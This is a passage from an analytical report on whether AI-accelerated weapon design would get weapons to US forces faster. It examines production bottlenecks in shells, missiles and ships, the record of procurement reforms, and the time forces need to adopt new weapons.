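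Slow design did not cause any of this. The Navy has had Tomahawk since the 1980s, the Army formed its first THAAD battery in 2008, and the newest of the three, the MSE version of Patriot, reached initial operational capability in 2016. Engineers still redesign parts when a supplier stops making a chip, and AI may help with that, but the factories already have drawings for complete missiles.

Even repeat orders of an old missile are slow to arrive. CSIS estimates that the Pentagon will need six months to sign the contract for the JASSM cruise missiles in its 2027 budget. The first missile should arrive 36 months after that, and the last one 11 months later. The 36-month wait is longer than the 33 months assumed earlier for the initial design of an entirely new weapon, even though the JASSM production line already seems to be running at full speed. The wait grows when orders exceed what a contractor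 can make, or when allies' missiles are built first.

### A shell that armies have fired for a century

The United States has also struggled to make enough artillery shells, which are far simpler than missiles. An Army report on DVIDS, *Strengthened Army industrial base doubles artillery production*, describes the production chain for the standard 155 mm shell. Steel goes from Ohio to two plants in Pennsylvania, which turn it into shell bodies. A plant in Iowa fills them with explosive, and plants in Virginia and Tennessee make most of the propellant and charges. The slowest step limits output, so expanding any other step adds no finished shells.

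The Army's production targets for 155mm shells rose quickly after Russia invaded Ukraine. In March 2023 it wanted to make 85,000 a month by 2028, according to Defense Daily's *Army Aims To Boost 155mm Ammo Production To 85,000 Rounds Per Month*. By that November it was making 28,000 a month and aiming for 100,000 a month by the end of 2025, if Congress provided the money.

The United States made 36,000 shells for 155-mm artillery in March 2026, according to the Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW's Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026), as reported in Peck (2026), *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155-mm ammo production*. The shortage is in the shells' metal bodies. A new plant in Mesquite, Texas, was supposed to supply 30,000 of them a month but had not made any that met the specification.

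The Army could reach 71,000 a month without Mesquite if its other expansions work, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The plan for Mesquite is now 20,000 a month, starting in 2027 at the earliest. The total would then be 91,000, which is still below the target the Army expected to meet in 2025.

Production of a newer design, the Army's multi-purpose 120 mm tank shell, has gone even worse. The contractor delivered 1.5 percent of the rounds due between 2021 and 2026, according to Peck (2026), *Production delays snag the US Army’s new 120mm tank shell*.

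### Rocket motors that many missiles share

Most American missiles, including Patriot and THAAD, use solid rocket motors, in which fuel and oxidiser form one rubbery block. Workers mix the propellant, pour it into a case and let it cure for days. Inspectors then X-ray it for cracks, which expose extra surface to the flame and can burst the motor. A factory can add mixers and ovens, but the need to handle explosives safely limits how much work it can do in one building.

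GAO reported in 2017 that the number of American companies making large solid rocket motors had fallen from six to two over about two decades. For much of that time, these companies depended on a single domestic producer of ammonium perchlorate, the usual oxidiser. Several start-ups have since begun making motors, and the Pentagon agreed in January 2026 to invest $1 billion in the motor business of L3Harris, one of the two established suppliers.

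New missiles draw on the same suppliers. If an AI-designed missile uses an existing motor, it competes with Patriot and other missiles for a limited supply. If it needs a new motor, it has to wait for that motor, as in the earlier critical-path example. A designer with better tools could help by choosing a motor that is easy to get, even if that reduces the missile's range.

### Submarines and destroyers

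Ships are a harder case because yards build few a year. The Navy has ordered two Virginia-class attack submarines in most years since 2011, but the two yards that build them have recently finished about 1.2 a year. At those rates, the backlog grows by about eight boats a decade. The yards are also building the larger Columbia-class submarines, which will carry nuclear missiles and have priority for workers.

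The Navy found in an April 2024 review that one group of Virginia-class submarines was about three years late and that the first Columbia-class submarine was 12 to 16 months late, an estimate that has since grown. Two of the main causes of the Columbia delay were the late bow section and turbine generators, which different companies make. Design tools that sped up the rest of the submarine would not have brought delivery forward while the yard was waiting for those parts.

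Surface ships have similar problems. Breaking Defense reported from GAO's 2026 audit that the first 13 Flight III destroyers after the lead ship were 55 months behind schedule, up from 41 a year earlier. It is unclear whether that is the combined delay for all 13 ships, about four months each, or the delay to each ship. The combined delay seems more likely, because an average slip of 14 months in one year would be extraordinary.

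GAO blamed the delays on trouble hiring workers at current wages, on suppliers and on frequent design changes. Better design tools might reduce the design changes, but they would not help a yard find welders. The Navy says the submarine industry alone needs to recruit more than 100,000 people over ten years.

Some ships do arrive on time. The Navy says it received a replenishment oiler, which refuels other ships at sea, in December 2025, within a month of the planned date. An oiler is much simpler than a submarine, and the yard had practice because this was the fifth of its class.

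The Navy is trying to make some of its new vessels easier to build. GAO reported that the Navy plans to use commercial standards where possible for its medium uncrewed surface vessels, so that more yards can compete. Designers can raise the production rate, *r*, by putting ease of manufacture ahead of performance. Helping them do this may be the most useful thing AI could do for shipbuilding at the design stage, but the Navy would have to accept a plainer ship.

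The Navy had planned to buy the first of its next attack submarines, SSN(X), in 2035 but moved the date to 2040 to save money. Officials say the budget will decide when construction can start, so finishing the design early would not bring that date forward by itself. AI might still be useful, because the United States has not done major design work on an attack submarine for about 25 years and the Navy lacks engineers with the right skills.

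Many of these problems are old. GAO (2026) told Congress in April that it had made 92 shipbuilding recommendations to the Navy since 2016 and that the Navy had yet to act on many of them.

### Chinese yards and production lines

A US Office of Naval Intelligence briefing slide that circulated in 2023 put China's shipbuilding capacity at about 23 million tons a year and America's at under 100,000, a ratio of more than 200 to one. This ratio, often cited as a measure of naval strength, mostly reflects the fact that China builds a large share of the world's merchant ships and the United States builds hardly any. A container ship has no military radar, missile launchers or nuclear reactor, so Chinese yards could not outbuild American yards in submarines by anything like the same ratio.

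The merchant business still helps the Chinese navy. Some yards build both merchant ships and warships, so civilian orders help pay for the docks and keep welders employed when the navy is buying less. In a long war, these yards could also repair damaged warships faster. American naval yards have almost no civilian work.

China has built large warships quickly. The first Type 055 destroyer, a ship of over 10,000 tons, entered service in January 2020, and the navy had eight about three years later, a high *r* for such a complex ship.

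Building the first combat aircraft of a new type is different from building a useful number of them. China did not develop its J-20 stealth fighter especially quickly, but its factories have since built hundreds, while the United States stopped producing the F-22 after 187. American industry can also build stealth aircraft in quantity when orders continue, as it has with the F-35.

### What a drawing leaves out

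A complete design does not contain everything workers need to know to build a weapon. They learn on the job how a particular press behaves, or how to tell from the colour of steel that it is ready, and they may never write it down. Scholars call this *tacit knowledge*, and a factory can lose it when workers leave.

The US government lost some of the knowledge needed to make Fogbank, a classified material in the W76 nuclear warhead. It made the material until 1989 and needed more in the 2000s to refurbish the warheads. Few records of the process remained, and most of the people who knew it had gone. The new batches failed for years, until engineers discovered that the modern process removed an essential impurity from one of the ingredients. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have recorded its role.

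In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (*International Security*, 2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli used this kind of knowledge to explain why rivals cannot easily copy American weapons. Before the First World War, they argued, Germany matched Britain's new Dreadnought battleships within a few years largely because its shipbuilding, steel and engineering firms could apply what they already knew. A modern fighter is harder to copy because it has far more parts, which affect one another in ways that only experienced teams understand.

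Chinese engineers seem to have had design data on American stealth aircraft, reportedly stolen by hackers, and may have had wreckage of an F-117 shot down over Serbia in 1999. China's early J-20 stealth fighters still flew with Russian engines. The most demanding parts of a fighter engine are its turbine blades, which work in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal. Each blade is grown as a single crystal with tiny cooling passages inside, and a manufacturer can know its shape without knowing how to make it reliably.

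China has since fitted its own engines to the J-20, which weakens the claim that tacit knowledge is a lasting barrier. But doing so took many years and a lot of money, so the Gillis' argument is more convincing as an explanation of delay than as a prediction that China would stay behind.

Like a stolen blueprint, a design from an AI model specifies what a factory should make but only part of how to make it. Engineers can ask the model questions about its design, which they can't do with a blueprint, and the model could also propose manufacturing steps. They would still have to try those steps on real metal.

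#### The Mesquite plant

The shell plant in Mesquite, Texas, is a useful test because the product was familiar. General Dynamics had long made shell bodies in Scranton, Pennsylvania, with a method dating from the Korean War. For Mesquite it chose a newer process from Repkon, a Turkish company, in which a fast-spinning machine squeezes hot steel into shape. It chose Repkon partly because the company already had a production line available.

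According to the news organisation ProPublica, Repkon had designed the line for an older shell made from a different steel. It refused to let the Army or General Dynamics inspect other customers' lines, and its staff answered few questions about how the equipment worked. The machines cracked or deformed the steel, and workers hit the presses with sledgehammers to keep them going. The Army spent $533 million, but the plant had produced no usable shells by July 2026.

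General Dynamics is now replacing most of the new machines with traditional ones like those in Scranton. The company disputes ProPublica's account, and many of the details come from former workers who did not see the whole project. Poor management and a rushed contract played a part, since the Army never required a full demonstration before ordering. But the case fits the idea that a manufacturer can own the machines and drawings without knowing how to use them.

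Missile and satellite programmes provide smaller examples. GAO attributed the delay to the second battery of the Dark Eagle hypersonic weapon to "missing, inconsistent, and unclear work standards for missile production". The contractor for a new group of GPS satellites moved some of the work on an amplifier to a subcontractor, and the technical changes this required delayed two satellites by an average of six months.

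#### The cost of changing the design

Frequent redesign can make a factory less productive. In aircraft production, a common rule of thumb is that each doubling of the number built cuts the labour per aircraft by about 20 percent. By that rule, the hundredth aircraft takes less than a quarter of the labour that the first did.

Building four aircraft designs in succession, 50 of each, would take roughly 50 percent more labour than building 200 aircraft of one design if workers had to start learning again each time. Some of the learning would carry over, especially if a new design changed only the software or a few parts. AI could make it cheap to design an improved version every year, but a force that adopts each one may end up with fewer weapons.

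### Whether low orders are to blame

A serious objection to treating factories as the limit is that companies build the capacity customers pay for, and the Pentagon spent decades buying few munitions. In this view, earlier budget decisions caused the shortfalls, and larger orders would remove them.

CSIS offers a lot of evidence that factories and shipyards limit how fast weapons can be fielded. After the Cold War, the Pentagon planned for short regional wars and encouraged its suppliers to merge. The number of large aerospace and defence contractors fell from 51 to five, and the survivors organised for efficient peacetime production, with little spare capacity. The services also tended to cut spending on munitions to pay for ships and aircraft, which are visible and last for decades.

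The Tomahawk shortage, for example, results from decisions the Navy made long before the war. The Navy and the other services bought an average of 86 missiles a year over the last decade. If they had bought 200 a year, about what the production line has recently been able to make, they would have had about 1,140 more by the start of the war, enough to replace all or most of those fired.

American forces fired more than 1,100 JASSMs, at least as many as Tomahawks, but CSIS expects the JASSM stock to recover within about a year. The Air Force had been buying nearly 500 a year for a decade, so a steady supply is already on the way. Both are long-range American cruise missiles, and the clearest difference between them is how many the Pentagon ordered.

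The objection is less convincing about how quickly new orders can fix the problem. Money for 155 mm shells has been available since 2022, but production is still at about a third of the target. JINSA (2026), a Washington advocacy group focused on US-Israeli security ties, argues that more orders alone will not overcome shortages of workers, suppliers and production facilities. CSIS partly agrees, saying that the problem is now time because munitions take two to four years to arrive after the contract.

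Suppliers also have reason to doubt that the orders will last. Air Force spending on missiles rose from $2.2 billion in 2021 to $6.0 billion in 2024, then fell 38 percent to $3.7 billion in 2026, according to figures in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Plans Major Boost in Spending and Research on Mass-Producing Munitions*. Planned spending for 2029 is $16.0 billion.

The Army's increase is uncertain too. Defense Daily's *Senate Defense Appropriators See ‘Risk’ With Army’s Reconciliation Plan* reports that barely a third of the Army's 2027 munitions money is in the regular budget, and the rest depends on a separate bill. Congress has also started 37 of the last 49 fiscal years with temporary funding, GAO found, and such funding restricts production increases. Multi-year contracts are the usual proposal for giving suppliers more certainty.

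It is unclear how many munitions the Pentagon needs. In November 2026, GAO's *DOD Munitions* found no overall plan linking production and funding to requirements, and found that the Army's increase in 155 mm shells did not follow from the Pentagon's total requirement. The 100,000 target might therefore be too high, so missing it might matter less than it seems.

Faster design has little effect on these weapons, whether low orders or limited capacity holds back production. Which of the two is the cause matters more for a new weapon, because today's production rates can change. If the Pentagon pays for a production line, tooling and suppliers while engineers are still designing, then *B* and *N/r* shrink, and the months saved in design make up a larger share of the total. The risk is that tests may force design changes after the Pentagon has paid for the line.

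The Patriot program will need both orders and production capacity. The Army has asked for 3,203 interceptors in the 2027 budget. With half of production going to other countries, delivering them would take almost ten years at the current rate and a little over three at the planned rate.

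## Checking procurement rules and the record of reform

Companies seldom build missiles without an order, so production of even a finished design waits until officials have approved a requirement, found the money and signed a contract. American officials have tried many times to shorten this wait. Several recent reforms removed rules without changing how engineers work, so their results help show how much of the delay the rules cause.

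### Requirements, money and contracts

A *requirement* is an approved statement of what a weapon must do. Until 2025 the services sent their most important requirements through a joint review that was supposed to take about 103 days. Critics often put the average above 800 days, counting the time a service spent writing and defending the documents. The review does the most harm when nobody will fund design work until it ends, but engineers do not always have to wait. LRASM prototypes flew in 2013, two years before the Pentagon's panel of senior officers approved the missile's detailed requirements.

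Funding takes longest to arrive for a project that nobody planned. The services settle their spending plans in the summer, about 15 months before the fiscal year starts on 1 October. The defence secretary's staff then review the plans, the president sends a budget to Congress, and Congress votes, often late. The Pentagon generally cannot start new projects while it is running on temporary funding.

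The yearly cut-off makes the benefit of faster design uneven. Suppose a design is ready in September 2026, too late for that summer's plans. The service includes it in its summer 2027 plans and gets the money in October 2028. If AI had finished the design three months earlier, in June 2026, the money could have come in October 2027, a year sooner. Finishing another eight months earlier, in October 2025, would have gained nothing more, because the design would have missed the 2025 cut-off. Over many projects, the average gain about equals the time the engineers saved, but any single project may gain a year or nothing.

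Officials can get money sooner by moving funds that Congress approved for something else, though large transfers need the agreement of congressional committees.

The budget process also affects which projects start. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), officials have to secure long-range funding before they understand whether a programme makes sense, and they spend quickly to avoid losing the money to another programme. Leading commercial companies review the case for a product at least every six months and commit the largest sums only after they have validated a basic version. A Pentagon office that did this might look slow for its first two years and have its budget cut.

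GAO's 2018 audit of 129 weapon contracts found that the time from the request for bids to the award ranged from less than a month to more than four years. Repeat orders can also be slow. CSIS expects the next JASSM contract to take six months to sign.

### The middle tier

Congress created the middle tier of acquisition in late 2015 and exempted it from the joint requirements review and most of the rules for major programmes. If those rules were the main cause of delay, programmes on this route should have fielded weapons much sooner.

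GAO found that 18 of 40 programmes entered the route with immature technology between 2018 and 2025, some of it only at readiness level 3 or 4. Eight such programmes are on the route now, and seven of them still have immature technology. The true number may be higher than 18, because 11 programmes started without identifying their critical technologies. The Army's XM30 fighting vehicle identified its critical technologies only this year, seven years after it joined, and several turned out to be immature.

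Some programmes have left the middle-tier route with nothing to field. The Navy, for example, ended its work on an air-launched hypersonic anti-ship missile early. The Navy's Conventional Prompt Strike and the Air Force's Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile have both delayed leaving the route by at least a year. The project to replace the B-52 bomber's engines has moved to the ordinary route for major programmes, and the Air Force now expects it to reach initial capability 14 years after it began on the middle tier.

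The F-15EX fighter used the route as intended, entering with its critical technologies at level 7 or higher and reaching full-rate production within five years. It also had a working production line, because it is an updated version of an aircraft that Boeing was already building for Qatar. Of the four programmes that entered the middle tier directly for fielding, it is the only one to have moved fully into production.

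A faster approval route therefore does little for a weapon whose sensor or engine does not work yet. AI might help such a programme by speeding up research on the sensor or engine, but not by speeding up the layout of the parts around it.

GAO recommended that programmes on fast routes start only with mature technology, or develop the immature parts separately, and the Pentagon agreed. The advice is sensible, but following it would shorten the recorded programme time even if no weapon arrived sooner. If a sensor takes four years to mature and the rest of the programme takes five, moving the sensor outside the programme cuts the recorded time from nine years to five, while the troops still wait nine years. They get a weapon sooner only if the service fields a version without the new sensor after five years and adds the sensor later. Of 23 middle tier programmes that GAO asked, 14 had no plans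 for such a *minimum viable product*, a first version with just enough capability to be useful.

### Flexible agreements and a headset

*Other transaction agreements* are contracts that Congress has exempted from most federal procurement rules. The Pentagon uses them mainly for prototypes. If the Pentagon chose the company by competition and the prototype succeeds, it can go straight to a production agreement without another competition. The exemption attracts companies that do not want to rebuild their accounting systems to suit the government.

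Pentagon spending through these agreements grew from under $2 billion a year in the mid-2010s to more than $15 billion in the 2020s. That growth shows that officials like them, but it is not evidence that weapons arrive sooner. The Pentagon has kept poor records of which prototype agreements led to later production, so it is hard to calculate how many resulted in a fielded weapon.

In 2018 the Army used this method to hire Microsoft to develop the Integrated Visual Augmentation System, a headset that shows soldiers maps and night vision in front of their eyes. A production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion followed in 2021. GAO reports that Microsoft made nearly 10,000 headsets of the first two versions, but they did not meet soldiers' needs and will go into storage, though some may be used for testing. After eight years and three efforts, no version is operational, and the Army is starting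 again with a new programme.

The case shows that contract speed and production numbers are poor measures of fielding. It does not show that flexible agreements are worse, because an ordinary contract might have taken longer to produce the same disappointing result. A flexible agreement also does not put money for large-scale production into the next budget, so a successful prototype can still have to wait for funding.

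### Replicator

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced Replicator, which was meant to field "multiple thousands" of cheap, expendable autonomous vehicles within 24 months. According to the Brookings Institution, the Pentagon also hoped to improve how it buys weapons more generally. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, reported three months after the announcement that the funding was uncertain and the details vague.

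For Replicator, the Pentagon selected several drones that companies had already developed, including the Switchblade 600, a small missile-like drone that circles before it attacks. Little design work was therefore needed, and a senior Pentagon official was pushing to clear obstacles. Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine critical of military spending, cited the Congressional Research Service as reporting that only hundreds of systems had materialised by August 2025. The exact number is classified, though The Washington Times (2025) also put it in the hundreds. Even if the target of "multiple thousands" meant only 2,000, Replicator delivered less than half of that on time.

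Officials described the result more favourably. T.S. Allen, who ran the drone effort until the early summer of 2025, said that his team had supplied "hundreds of drones to warfighters" and had "thousands more on contract", according to DefenseScoop (2025). *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025) describes the goal as procuring thousands of drones, but the original goal was to field them. If a signed contract counts as success, the measure leaves out the time needed to manufacture the drones.

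Supporters also argue that Replicator changed how the Pentagon buys, which may matter more than the number of drones. The large drone purchase that followed offers some evidence for this.

### Drone Dominance

The Drone Dominance Program, a $1.1 billion effort to buy small one-way attack drones in six-month rounds, awards contracts very quickly by Pentagon standards. Companies bring drones to a contest called a gauntlet, where the military tries them out and places orders with the winners. The first contest ended in March 2026. By June the Pentagon had ordered 30,000 drones and planned to order 60,000 more in September, according to dpa-AFX's *War Department Buys 30000 Drones, Ordering 60,000 More*.

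Deliveries have been slower. In June the services had accepted a first batch, and nearly 2,000 more drones had shipped. By August component shortages were slowing deliveries from the 11 winners, according to *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026). Rules on where parts come from add to the difficulty. Travis Metz, who helps run the programme, estimated that the vast majority of drones bought in an earlier phase had Chinese motors, which companies in the second contest could not use. He said the programme would have ordered just under 200,000 drones by February 2027, according to HotNews.ro's *Pentagonul recunoaște că SUA se află la ani distanță de capacitatea Ucrainei*, a Romanian report of a Reuters interview. That is less than two weeks of output for Ukraine, which makes about 500,000 a month.

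The programme cut contracting time from years to months, but motors and other parts then held up the drones. Some of this delay also comes from policy, because the government banned Chinese parts for security reasons. A waiver would speed deliveries but create dependence on a rival.

### LUCAS and its dates

Pentagon reformers most readily cite the Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS) as a success. It is a one-way attack drone made by SpektreWorks, a small Arizona company, and modelled on Iran's Shahed-136. In July 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the services to buy cheap drones faster, and the Pentagon displayed LUCAS within days. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, announced its first LUCAS squadron that December. American forces used the drone in the war with Iran, which began at the end of February 2026.

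By those dates, about five months passed from order to squadron. But the drone was already flying when Hegseth gave the order, and SpektreWorks had earlier built a similar aircraft as a practice target for air defence crews. The five months were therefore spent buying and deploying an existing design.

The count could also start in September 2022, when Russia was first known to have used the Shahed-136 in Ukraine and the usefulness of such a weapon became hard to miss. By that count, the United States took 39 months to field its own version. That is still much faster than the averages for major programmes, but LUCAS is far simpler than most of the weapons in those averages. It copied a proven idea, uses a small engine and carries no crew.

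The quantity is smaller than the publicity suggests. In November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had delivered more than 25,000 drone and counter-drone systems to Central Command that year. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*, over 24,000 of them were for shooting drones down and just over 1,300 were one-way attack drones. The announcement did not specify how many of these attack drones were LUCAS. American forces made about 13,000 strikes in the campaign against Iran, so 1,300 drones would cover a tenth of the strikes in a similar campaign. That is probably enough to matter for some targets, and LUCAS has a better claim to fielded capability than anything Replicator had delivered by its deadline.

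### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

Since 2025 the Pentagon and Congress have changed the rules for all three queues. Hegseth ended the joint requirements system and left most requirements to the individual services. This removes a layer of review, but a service's own review can still take just as long. His staff also set up the Joint Acceleration Reserve to pay for urgent work outside the normal budget plan.

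The Pentagon's Acquisition Transformation Strategy followed in November 2025. It groups programmes into portfolios by purpose, so that one senior official can move effort from a failing project to a better one. It also raises the possibility of a new route to deliver *kill chains* within 24 months of a request, using commercial products. A kill chain is the linked sensors, communications and weapons needed to find and hit a target. For middle-tier programmes, the strategy introduces plans for maturing technology, which addresses the weakness GAO found.

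Congress wrote related changes into the defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. The act requires the defence secretary to ensure that the buying system delivers capabilities quickly and cost-effectively. It also supports managing weapons by portfolio, directs the Pentagon to involve users directly and to experiment, and favours commercial products. Most of these changes take effect through guidance that officials still have to write. Nearly all the programmes in the current statistics started under the old rules, so no cycle time yet reflects the strategy or the act.

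#### The Barrier Removal Board

The reform most closely linked to AI came in January 2026, when the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, set up a Barrier Removal Board in its AI strategy. The board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. Its targets include rules on data sharing, testing, certification, contracting and hiring, as well as *authorisations to operate*, the security approvals that software needs before it can run on military networks. Hegseth said that the Pentagon would now treat such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to the Department of War's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

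The strategy also started seven "pace-setting projects". One of them, Open Arsenal, is meant to turn intelligence about enemy equipment into weapons "in hours not years". Each project had six months, until 9 July 2026, to give a first demonstration with its intended users.

The Pentagon missed that deadline and had not commented on the projects' status by mid-August, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026) in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. They credit the Pentagon with removing rules that were overdue for removal, but argue that it has not built up the staff and test facilities needed to judge what it now adopts so quickly. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that congressional auditors found the Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February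 2026.

Missing a first deadline is weak evidence against the board, because the projects were new and some of the work may be secret. The limits of its power are a better reason for caution. It cannot waive the law that requires DOT&E to approve the operational test plans of major programmes, spend money that Congress has not approved, or add capacity at a test range. It can probably help most with software, where getting an authorisation to operate may take longer than writing the code.

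Frequent reorganisation makes these reforms hard to judge. The Defense Innovation Unit, which ran Replicator, became one of the core offices under a single chief technology officer in January 2026, according to *Department Of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight. In July the Pentagon combined the unit with two other offices under a new manager for unmanned systems. If drones arrive faster in 2027, it will be difficult to tell which of these changes was responsible.

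### What earlier reforms achieved

In his history *Defense Acquisition Reform, 1960–2009* (2011), J. Ronald Fox, a Harvard Business School professor and former Army official, found that more than two dozen major studies over nearly fifty years had described much the same problems, including late deliveries, rising costs and weapons that fell short of their promised performance. Reformers repeatedly changed the rules but left the incentives mostly alone. Officers who managed programmes moved on after a few years, so they rarely had to deal with the results of an optimistic schedule, and companies had reason to overpromise to win contracts. The 2025 strategy calls for leaders to stay in important posts for longer, which would address one of Fox's complaints if the services follow it.

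In 2014, David McNicol and Linda Wu of the Institute for Defense Analyses tested the effect of reforms statistically by comparing growth in cost per weapon across programmes approved under different acquisition policies since 1970. Costs grew much more in programmes approved when the defence budget was tight. A likely reason is that a service can then fit in a new programme only by assuming that it will be cheap. Once McNicol and Wu allowed for budget conditions, they found little sign that changes in policy had affected cost growth.

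Their study measured cost rather than time, but its results are consistent with CSIS's finding of no significant change in cycle times over decades of reform. Both studies grouped programmes by era, so they could have missed a reform that helped one kind of weapon and hurt another. Even so, they make it unwise to assume that the current reforms will work just because their aims are sensible.

### Rules, technology, money or staff

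For the most expensive weapons, immature technology is the best-supported explanation for slow programmes. Programmes that bypassed many of the procurement rules were still slow when they began with immature technology, while the F-15EX, which used mature technology, was quick. The evidence is not conclusive, because immature technology is usually found in ambitious weapons, which would be slow to build anyway.

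Procurement rules matter more when the product is small or already exists, as with the P-8 squadron's planning tool. LUCAS also seems to have arrived sooner because senior officials pushed it past the usual steps. The complaint about bureaucracy is therefore strongest for products AI can design fastest, such as software and simple drones.

Unstable funding affects both groups. It delays the start of new projects and leaves suppliers unsure whether to expand. It also encourages the optimistic plans that McNicol and Wu's results suggest. Funding, scheduling or management problems were common in the delayed programmes that DOT&E studied, but that category is too broad to separate the effects of funding from those of poor planning.

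Staff cuts cannot explain the long averages, because most of the programmes were late before the cuts began in 2025. The cuts may still slow programmes over the next few years. GAO found that 37 of 48 programmes had lost staff. One office lost 38 percent of its core personnel in a year and replaced only a third of them. Another said that an outside recruit needs eight months to a year to be hired, get a security clearance and learn enough to be useful. The Pentagon is losing experienced contracting staff while trying to sign contracts faster, and its new commercial methods need such staff at least as much as the old ones did.

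### Whether the path got shorter

Reforms can shorten a project's reported length without getting the weapon to its users any sooner, usually by counting from a later start or to an earlier finish. The same project can therefore look quick or slow depending on the dates used.

| Project | Favourable count | Stricter count |
|---|---|---|
| B-52 engines | About 7 years from the start of full development to initial capability (planned) | 14 years from entry into the middle tier (planned) |
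| LUCAS | 5 months from Hegseth's order to the first squadron | 39 months from Russia's first known use of the Shahed-136 |
| Replicator | Thousands of drones delivered or on contract | Hundreds delivered by the deadline |
| Army headset | Nearly 10,000 produced | None operational after eight years |

GAO avoids one version of this problem by counting a major programme's duration from the start of any middle tier work, which is why it lists the B-52 engines as a 14-year project. A programme's own reports may start counting later and so show a shorter duration.

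The safest starting point for measuring how long a weapon takes to field is an event that a reform cannot change, such as the date when a commander asked for the weapon or when the government first paid for its main technology. The end point should be the date when the capability is fielded. Incentive payments can also obscure that date. GAO found that the F-35's delivery incentives allowed the contractor to deliver an aircraft up to 60 days late and still earn part of the on-time fee.

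Average programme times can also fall because the Pentagon chooses easier projects. Suppose upgrades take five years and new weapons take 13. With five of each, the average is nine years. If the next ten programmes include eight upgrades and two new weapons, the average falls to 6.6 years, even though neither type takes less time. Choosing more upgrades may be wise, but it isn't evidence that the rules improved. Comparing the same type of weapon before and after the rule change, with cancelled programmes included, is a better test.

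Delays can also shift to after delivery. If a service skips a review and its mechanics then spend two years correcting a fault the review would have caught, the programme's record will show only the time saved. An assessor should therefore check how many of the weapons were usable a year after delivery.

The Barrier Removal Board could be judged this way. The Department of War strategy requires monthly reports on how quickly each pace-setting project deploys its product, and separately orders measures of how much people use the AI systems. If the Pentagon published those figures, the date work on each project actually began, and the rules the board waived, outsiders could check which waivers got tools to users sooner.

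## Checking whether forces can use the new weapon

A unit that receives a weapon may still need months or years to fight well with it. In May 2023 the United States agreed to the transfer of F-16 fighters to Ukraine, and top Ukrainian pilots began training soon afterwards. The first jets arrived 15 months after the agreement. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) reports that Ukraine then needed several more months, during which there were crashes linked to pilot error, before it could fly the aircraft consistently. Slow decisions by the donor governments probably caused part of the delay, but design work caused none of it, because the F-16 had been in service for over 40 years.

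### Money, reorganisation and method

Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, attributes such delays to limited adoption capacity, which depends on a force's money and its ability to change how it recruits, trains and operates. A weapon that is cheap and fits existing units spreads quickly, so its first owner's advantage is brief. If the weapon is cheap but requires difficult reorganisation, a young or flexible force may overtake an established one. If it is expensive and requires difficult reorganisation, few states adopt it, and the leaders can stay ahead for decades.

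On this theory, an assessor should look at how much a new weapon changes a unit's work. LRASM went onto bombers that already carried a similar missile, so crews had to learn new procedures but squadrons did not have to reorganise. A drone swarm that replaces a company of tanks would need new units, new career paths and a new supply system. AI might speed up the design of both weapons, but forces would still take much longer to absorb the swarm.

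The theory is hard to apply before a war because nobody has a good measure of how flexible an army is. When Horowitz studied which terrorist groups adopted suicide bombing, he measured flexibility by a group's age. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for security scholars, replied that size would be a better measure.

Stephen Biddle, another political scientist, puts more weight on method. He argues in *Military Power* that since 1917–18 success in land battles has depended mainly on *force employment*, the doctrine and tactics with which armies use their equipment. The best methods, which he calls the modern system, include cover, concealment, dispersion, suppressing fire and independent manoeuvre by small units.

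Biddle tested this on battles where numbers or technology seemed likely to explain the result, according to *Transformation*, Ashbrook's review of his book. In March 1918 the Germans broke through the British lines with hardly any tanks. In July 1944 the British attacked near Caen with more than a thousand tanks but failed to break out.

Biddle argues that technology matters but that its effect depends on force employment, so better weapons do the most damage to troops who expose themselves. Defence IQ's *Advanced ISR sensors and their impact on 'Military Power'* points out that the battlefield has changed since he wrote. If new sensors can reliably find dispersed and hidden troops, good tactics will protect them less and a technical lead will count for more.

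### Tanks in France and Germany

The fall of France in 1940 is a good test of these theories because the losing side had enough good tanks. France had roughly 3,000 modern tanks against about 2,500 in the German attack, and many of the French tanks had thicker armour and bigger guns. The Germans attacked on 10 May, crossed the river Meuse within four days and reached the Channel on 20 May. France signed an armistice on 22 June.

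The Treaty of Versailles had forbidden Germany to own tanks, but in October 1935 it openly formed its first three armoured divisions. Each put tanks, motorised infantry, engineers and artillery under one commander. By May 1940 Germany had ten armoured divisions, several of which had fought in Poland. The French army spread many of its tanks among battalions that supported the infantry. It formed its first heavy armoured divisions in January 1940, so they had four months to prepare, compared with 55 for the oldest German ones. On 15 May German tanks caught one of the French divisions in Belgium while many of its tanks were waiting for fuel, and destroyed most of it.

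French tanks also had faults that their armour could not make up for. In most, the commander had to load and aim the gun as well as direct the crew, and many had no radio. This design suited an army that expected tanks to advance at infantry pace under a detailed plan. Better design tools would probably have given France a better tank for the same way of fighting.

Organisation does not fully explain the German victory. The French cavalry had been building its own mechanised divisions since the mid-1930s, and two of them held up German tanks near Hannut in Belgium for about two days, although one was only a few months old. Luck also mattered. Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, calls the German plan a gamble. Weisiger (2025) points out in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that Allied generals could have cut off the attackers if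 they had recognised the plan sooner and moved troops to the Ardennes.

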